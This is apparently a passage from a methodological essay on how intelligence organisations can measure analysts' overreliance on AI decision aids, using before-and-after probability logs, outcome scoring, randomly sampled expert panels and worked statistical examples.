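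The agency must keep the experimental judgments out of its reports and should not use questions on which the participants are currently advising anyone. To avoid inventing recommendations, it can find questions on which two real aids disagree and randomly choose which aid's recommendation each analyst sees. One of the two recommendations must still be wrong, so the bound holds, but only for such questions.

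## How could an intelligence organisation measure reliance in live work?

An intelligence organisation can measure reliance in live work by logging each judgment before and after the analyst sees the aid's advice. It can then score the judgments whose answers become known and ask a panel to decide the answers for a random sample of the rest. The random sample lets the evaluator estimate reliance in the unresolved cases without assuming that they resemble the resolved ones.

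### The procedure

1. The analyst phrases the judgment as a yes/no question and enters a first probability. The software hides the aid's advice until then.
2. The software stores the advice exactly as the analyst saw it, with the date and the version of the aid.
3. The analyst enters a final probability straight away, before reading any new reports.
4. On the same day, a colleague who has not seen the advice writes the resolution rule, which sets a review date and defines what counts as "yes".
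5. On the review date, the evaluator scores every judgment that the rule settles.
6. The evaluator sends a random sample of the others to a panel that knows neither what the aid advised nor what the analyst decided.

A suitable example comes from Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a report by the RAND Corporation. They discuss an assistant imagined by Joseph Gartin, a former CIA official. It tells an analyst who covers the fictional country of Farlandia that the base rate for a no-confidence vote in similar situations is 67%. The log might read:

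| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Question | Will Farlandia's parliament hold a no-confidence vote by 30 June? |
| First probability | 40% |
| Advice | 67% (version 3 of the aid, 4 March) |
| Final probability | 55% |
| Resolution rule | "Yes" if the parliament's official record lists a vote, even if the government survives it |
| Review date | 1 July |

The analyst has moved from "no" to "yes", which counts as a switch, and the weight of advice is 15/27, or 0.56.

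Having a colleague write the rule prevents the advice from influencing whether the judgment resolves. Waiting until the review date avoids the bias from questions that close early. If the government acts on a judgment in a way that could have changed the outcome, the evaluator moves the case to the unresolved group instead of discarding it. Explanations of past events go into the same group. For example, an analyst can give a probability that a president dismissed his army chief because he feared a coup, but no rule is likely to settle the question.

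### Combining outcomes with the panel's verdicts

In the earlier example of 200 disagreements between analysts and their aid, 120 resolved and 80 did not. The resolved cases gave an overreliance rate of 25%. Suppose the evaluator now draws 20 of the 80 unresolved cases at random, and the panel finds that the aid was wrong in 6 of them. Analysts had followed the aid in 4 of those 6. Each sampled case represents four unresolved ones, so the evaluator multiplies the sample by four:

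| | Resolved | Panel's sample | Sample × 4 | Estimate for all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, followed | 6 | 4 | 16 | 22 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 18 | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| Right advice, followed | 54 | 11 | 44 | 98 |
| Right advice, rejected | 42 | 3 | 12 | 54 |
| Total | 120 | 20 | 80 | 200 |

Overreliance = (6 + 16) / (24 + 24) = 22/48 = 46%

RSR falls from 0.75 in the resolved cases to 0.54 overall, while RAIR rises from 0.56 to 0.64. The analysts can still tell good advice from bad to some extent, but less well than the resolved cases suggested.

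The sample also tests the Begg and Greenes correction, which gave 33%. That correction assumed that the aid was wrong in 6 of the 60 unresolved cases where analysts followed it. If so, a random sample of 15 of those cases would include 4 or more with wrong advice only about 3% of the time. The panel found 4, so the assumption was probably false.

The estimate of 46% is very rough because the sample is so small. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 27% to 65% for these 200 cases. This is narrower than the 14% to 79% possible without a sample, and it suggests that 25% is too low, but analysts could still be following a third of the wrong advice or more than half.

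That range also assumes that the panel makes no mistakes. Each verdict counts four times, so one error can noticeably change the estimate. If the aid was right in one of the 4 cases where the panel thought analysts had followed wrong advice, the estimate falls from 46% to 41%. The evaluator should therefore correct for panel error where possible.

The estimate may also combine two standards, because outcomes show what was true, while a panel may only be able to judge what the evidence warranted. An evaluator can check how much this matters by including some resolved cases among those the panel judges, without revealing the outcomes. If overreliance in those cases is 25% when scored against outcomes and 40% when scored against the panel's judgments, part of the gap between the resolved and unresolved cases comes from the change of standard or from panel error.

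### Why the aid's mistakes limit precision

The evaluator has 140 scored disagreements in the example, but the aid was wrong in just 30 of them, and only those can show overreliance. If every disagreement receives an answer and true overreliance is 30%, the approximate margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / number of wrong-advice cases)

| Disagreements scored | Share in which the aid was wrong | Wrong-advice cases | Margin in percentage points |
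|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 80 | ±10 |
| 400 | 20% | 80 | ±10 |
| 800 | 10% | 80 | ±10 |
| 800 | 5% | 40 | ±14 |
| 200 | 5% | 10 | ±28 |

An organisation can therefore learn less about overreliance from 800 disagreements with a good aid than from 200 with a poor one. If it improves its aid, it will need to collect data for longer or accept a less precise estimate.

In the example, the best use of extra effort is to have the panel review more cases. If it reviewed 40 of the unresolved cases instead of 20 and found the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 35% to 56%. The evaluator could also sample more heavily from cases where the aid is likely to be wrong, such as those where a second aid disagrees with it. The evaluator would then need to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a case with a one-in-two chance counts twice and one with a one-in-eight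 chance counts eight times.

### What intelligence organisations have done

The closest precedent for the scoring is a Canadian study, *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2013), which scored 1,422 forecasts from intelligence memoranda and the reports of interdepartmental committees. Mandel and Irwin later reviewed about a decade of such research, in three phases, and added new analyses of the same data. The high accuracy and underconfidence described earlier appeared whether or not analysts had given numeric probabilities. Mandel and Irwin recommend that intelligence organisations track their accuracy routinely, for accountability and to learn from the results.

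This work shows that an intelligence organisation can score its forecasts over many years. It does not measure reliance, because the researchers scored finished forecasts rather than judgments made before and after advice from an aid. An organisation with a similar system would need to add the panel and the first three steps of the procedure.

The RAND report is about decision aids, but Ish and colleagues left the relationship between analysts and the system outside its scope. They sort aids by function:

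- Automated analysis changes data or draws conclusions from them, for example by translating and summarising intercepted messages.
- Information prioritisation selects what an analyst should read first.
- Collection support directs the gathering of new intelligence, such as where to point a camera.
- Evaluation support checks the quality of reports or how well they match the organisation's priorities.

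The log works best for automated analysis that gives a conclusion an analyst can accept or reject. An aid that ranks documents doesn't do this, but analysts can still rely on it too much by never opening the documents it ranks low. An organisation can use random sampling here too, to estimate how many useful documents analysts miss. If analysts leave 1,000 low-ranked documents unread and a colleague finds 2 useful ones in a random sample of 50, the analysts have missed an estimated 40, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 140.

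Ish and colleagues also warn against small tests of an aid's accuracy. In their example, a system that identifies tanks labels 72 of 100 test images correctly, but its accuracy on millions of images would be 67.5%. An error of that size can reverse the advice to analysts. By the accuracy-maximiser's rule, an analyst who is right 70% of the time should follow the aid if its accuracy is 72% but ignore it if its accuracy is 67.5%.

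Stephen Hood of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the United States, tested people from the intelligence agencies. In one experiment from his monograph *The Devil You Don’t Know* (National Intelligence University, 2023), 75 imagery analysts agreed to count four-door sedans in four satellite images, and 47 finished. Two other analysts had established the right counts, agreeing 92% of the time and settling the remaining differences by discussion. For each image, an aid recommended a number that Hood had generated at random around the right count. Some participants saw only that number. Others saw a table of estimates from six supposed models and had to identify the recommended one by checking which model fitted the data best.

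Those who saw the table were more accurate, with an average error of 3.9 cars compared with 6.1. They reported relying on the aid slightly less than the other group (3.35 against 3.72 on a seven-point scale), but their answers were no further from its recommendations. (The monograph's opening summary reverses the difference in self-reported reliance.) This mismatch between reported reliance and behaviour supports logging what analysts do instead of asking them how much they rely on an aid.

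Hood measured reliance by the distance between answer and advice, but did not record analysts' judgments before they saw the advice. An analyst who counted eight cars without help would therefore appear to rely completely on an aid that also recommended eight. The tasks were also artificial. Hood's main recommendation, that managers should judge an aid by the results analysts achieve with it as well as by its own error rate, still applies to live work.

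American agencies are planning aids that will be harder to evaluate. According to Government Executive (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described AI "coworkers" in April 2026 that would help analysts draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with professional standards. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that he expected every CIA analytic platform to include them within two years.

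If the aid drafts the key judgments, an analyst may never form an independent one, so the software would have to ask the analyst for a probability before producing the draft. Even then, the log would not record all of the aid's influence. The aid could omit a hypothesis that the analyst would otherwise have considered, and no yes/no question about the remaining hypotheses would reveal this. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, counts forming hypotheses and weighing competing interpretations among an analyst's central tasks.

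When a machine writes a report alone, no analyst makes a first judgment. Reliance then depends on the person who decides whether to accept the report, so that person should answer the report's main questions before opening it.

Official standards are still developing. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* quotes Ellis as saying that analysts were experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite insights from AI, and it lists questions such as how much confidence machine-generated insights deserve. Good answers would help analysts decide when to follow an aid, but an agency would still need to measure whether they follow it in the right cases. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies, is writing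 a policy framework and standards, mainly to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other technical tools.

### Workload

Mandel attributes the lack of accuracy tracking partly to the time it takes. The Canadian unit's 15 analysts wrote about 570 judgments a year. If analysts and an aid disagreed on 34% of these, as in the first example of 100 cases, they would disagree on about 190 judgments a year. At five minutes per judgment, each analyst would spend just over three hours a year on the log. If three experts each spent two hours per case on 20 unresolved cases, they would need 120 hours, more than twice the analysts' combined logging time.

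Keeping the log also benefits analysts immediately. Mandel explains in *Policy Options* that recording numbers reminded the Canadian analysts what their words for probability were supposed to mean.

An organisation can reduce the work by logging a random share of judgments, but it will then take longer to collect enough cases in which the aid gave wrong advice. The software should select which judgments to log, because analysts might skip the log when they are busy, which may be when they rely on the aid most. Many participants can drop out even in a short study. When Hood asked 124 business analysts and editors to find errors in texts, 89% of those who could choose how the aid presented its advice finished, compared with 45% of the others.

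### Careless or altered first judgments

Analysts who know that they can revise their answer may put little thought into the first one, which can make the aid look more helpful than it is. Suppose analysts switch to the right answer in 60 of 100 cases where their first answer was wrong and the aid was right, for a RAIR of 0.60. Carelessness then leads to wrong first answers in 20 more cases that they would normally have got right, and they correct all 20 after seeing the advice. RAIR rises to 80/120, or 0.67, though the 20 extra corrections only repair mistakes that the procedure caused.

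Analysts may also change a first judgment because somebody will read it. They might enter 50% to avoid being wrong, or guess the aid's output so that they don't appear to depend on it. Some might consult another aid first.

The organisation can test for these problems by withholding the aid in a small random share of low-stakes cases and asking for a single, final judgment. If analysts are right in 75% of those cases but only 65% of their logged first judgments are right, they are probably not taking the first judgments seriously. Many first judgments at exactly 50% are another warning sign. The organisation can't tell from this comparison which individual entries are unreliable, so it can't fully repair the data.

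### Fear of individual scores

Gartin's imaginary assistant also tells the analyst that her "personal accuracy rating" has fallen three points to 47%. Analysts who expect to be scored this way have a strong reason to manipulate the log.

An overreliance score for an individual analyst would also be nearly meaningless. In the example, 15 analysts would share an estimated 48 cases of wrong advice, or about three each. Even if every analyst followed wrong advice 46% of the time, about a quarter of those with three cases would score 0% or 100% by chance. The organisation should therefore replace names with codes, report results only for groups, and keep the log out of performance reviews. Mandel and Irwin's goal of accountability can apply to the organisation as a whole.

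Analysts may not believe such promises, particularly in a small unit where colleagues can guess who wrote what. Giving the log to an evaluator outside the analysts' chain of command would make the promises more credible.

### Secrecy

An organisation may not want to reveal how often its analysts are wrong, but it can publish scores without publishing the judgments. The public data set of 1,514 Canadian forecasts from Mandel and Barnes's study includes the analyst's experience and each forecast's difficulty, importance, time frame, probability, outcome and Brier score. A data set on reliance could add the analyst's first probability and the aid's advice and version.

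Restricted reporting is a harder problem for the panel. If an analyst rejected the aid because of a report that the experts are not allowed to read, the experts could wrongly conclude that the aid was right. Dropping such cases would make the sample less representative, so the evaluator needs at least a few experts with wide access. Cases that nobody on the panel can judge should remain in the results as unknown.

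### Aids that change before their advice resolves

An organisation may replace its aid several times before a one-year forecast resolves. Combining the versions can hide a large change in reliance:

| | Disagreements | Aid wrong | Wrong advice followed | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| New version | 100 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Both | 200 | 50 | 14 | 28% |

The combined figure mostly describes the old version, which made most of the mistakes. When the new version is wrong, analysts follow its advice far more often, perhaps because it is usually right, but the evidence for this is only ten cases.

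Changing how an aid presents its advice can also affect how much people rely on it. Hood asked online volunteers to decide which invented films to produce, with advice from an aid. Those he had led to feel they lacked expertise accepted more of the advice if its format had changed between the practice round and the real task, for instance from "likely" to "75%". The log should therefore record changes to the display as well as to the model.

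One solution is to keep the old version for a while and randomly assign some analysts to use it, so that both versions are used on similar questions. If the old version is too weak or insecure to keep, the organisation can run the new one on every logged question that is still open and compare its answers with the old version's. If few answers differ, the old results may still be a useful guide to the new version's accuracy. They are a weaker guide to how analysts will respond to it, because a more persuasive explanation could change their reliance even when the answer stays the same.

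The panel can also help, because it can assess judgments before their outcomes are known. An organisation could send it a random sample of all new judgments each month, including those that will resolve later, and ask what the evidence warranted. This would give an early estimate of reliance on the current version. When some of those judgments resolve, the evaluator can compare the outcomes with the panel's verdicts.
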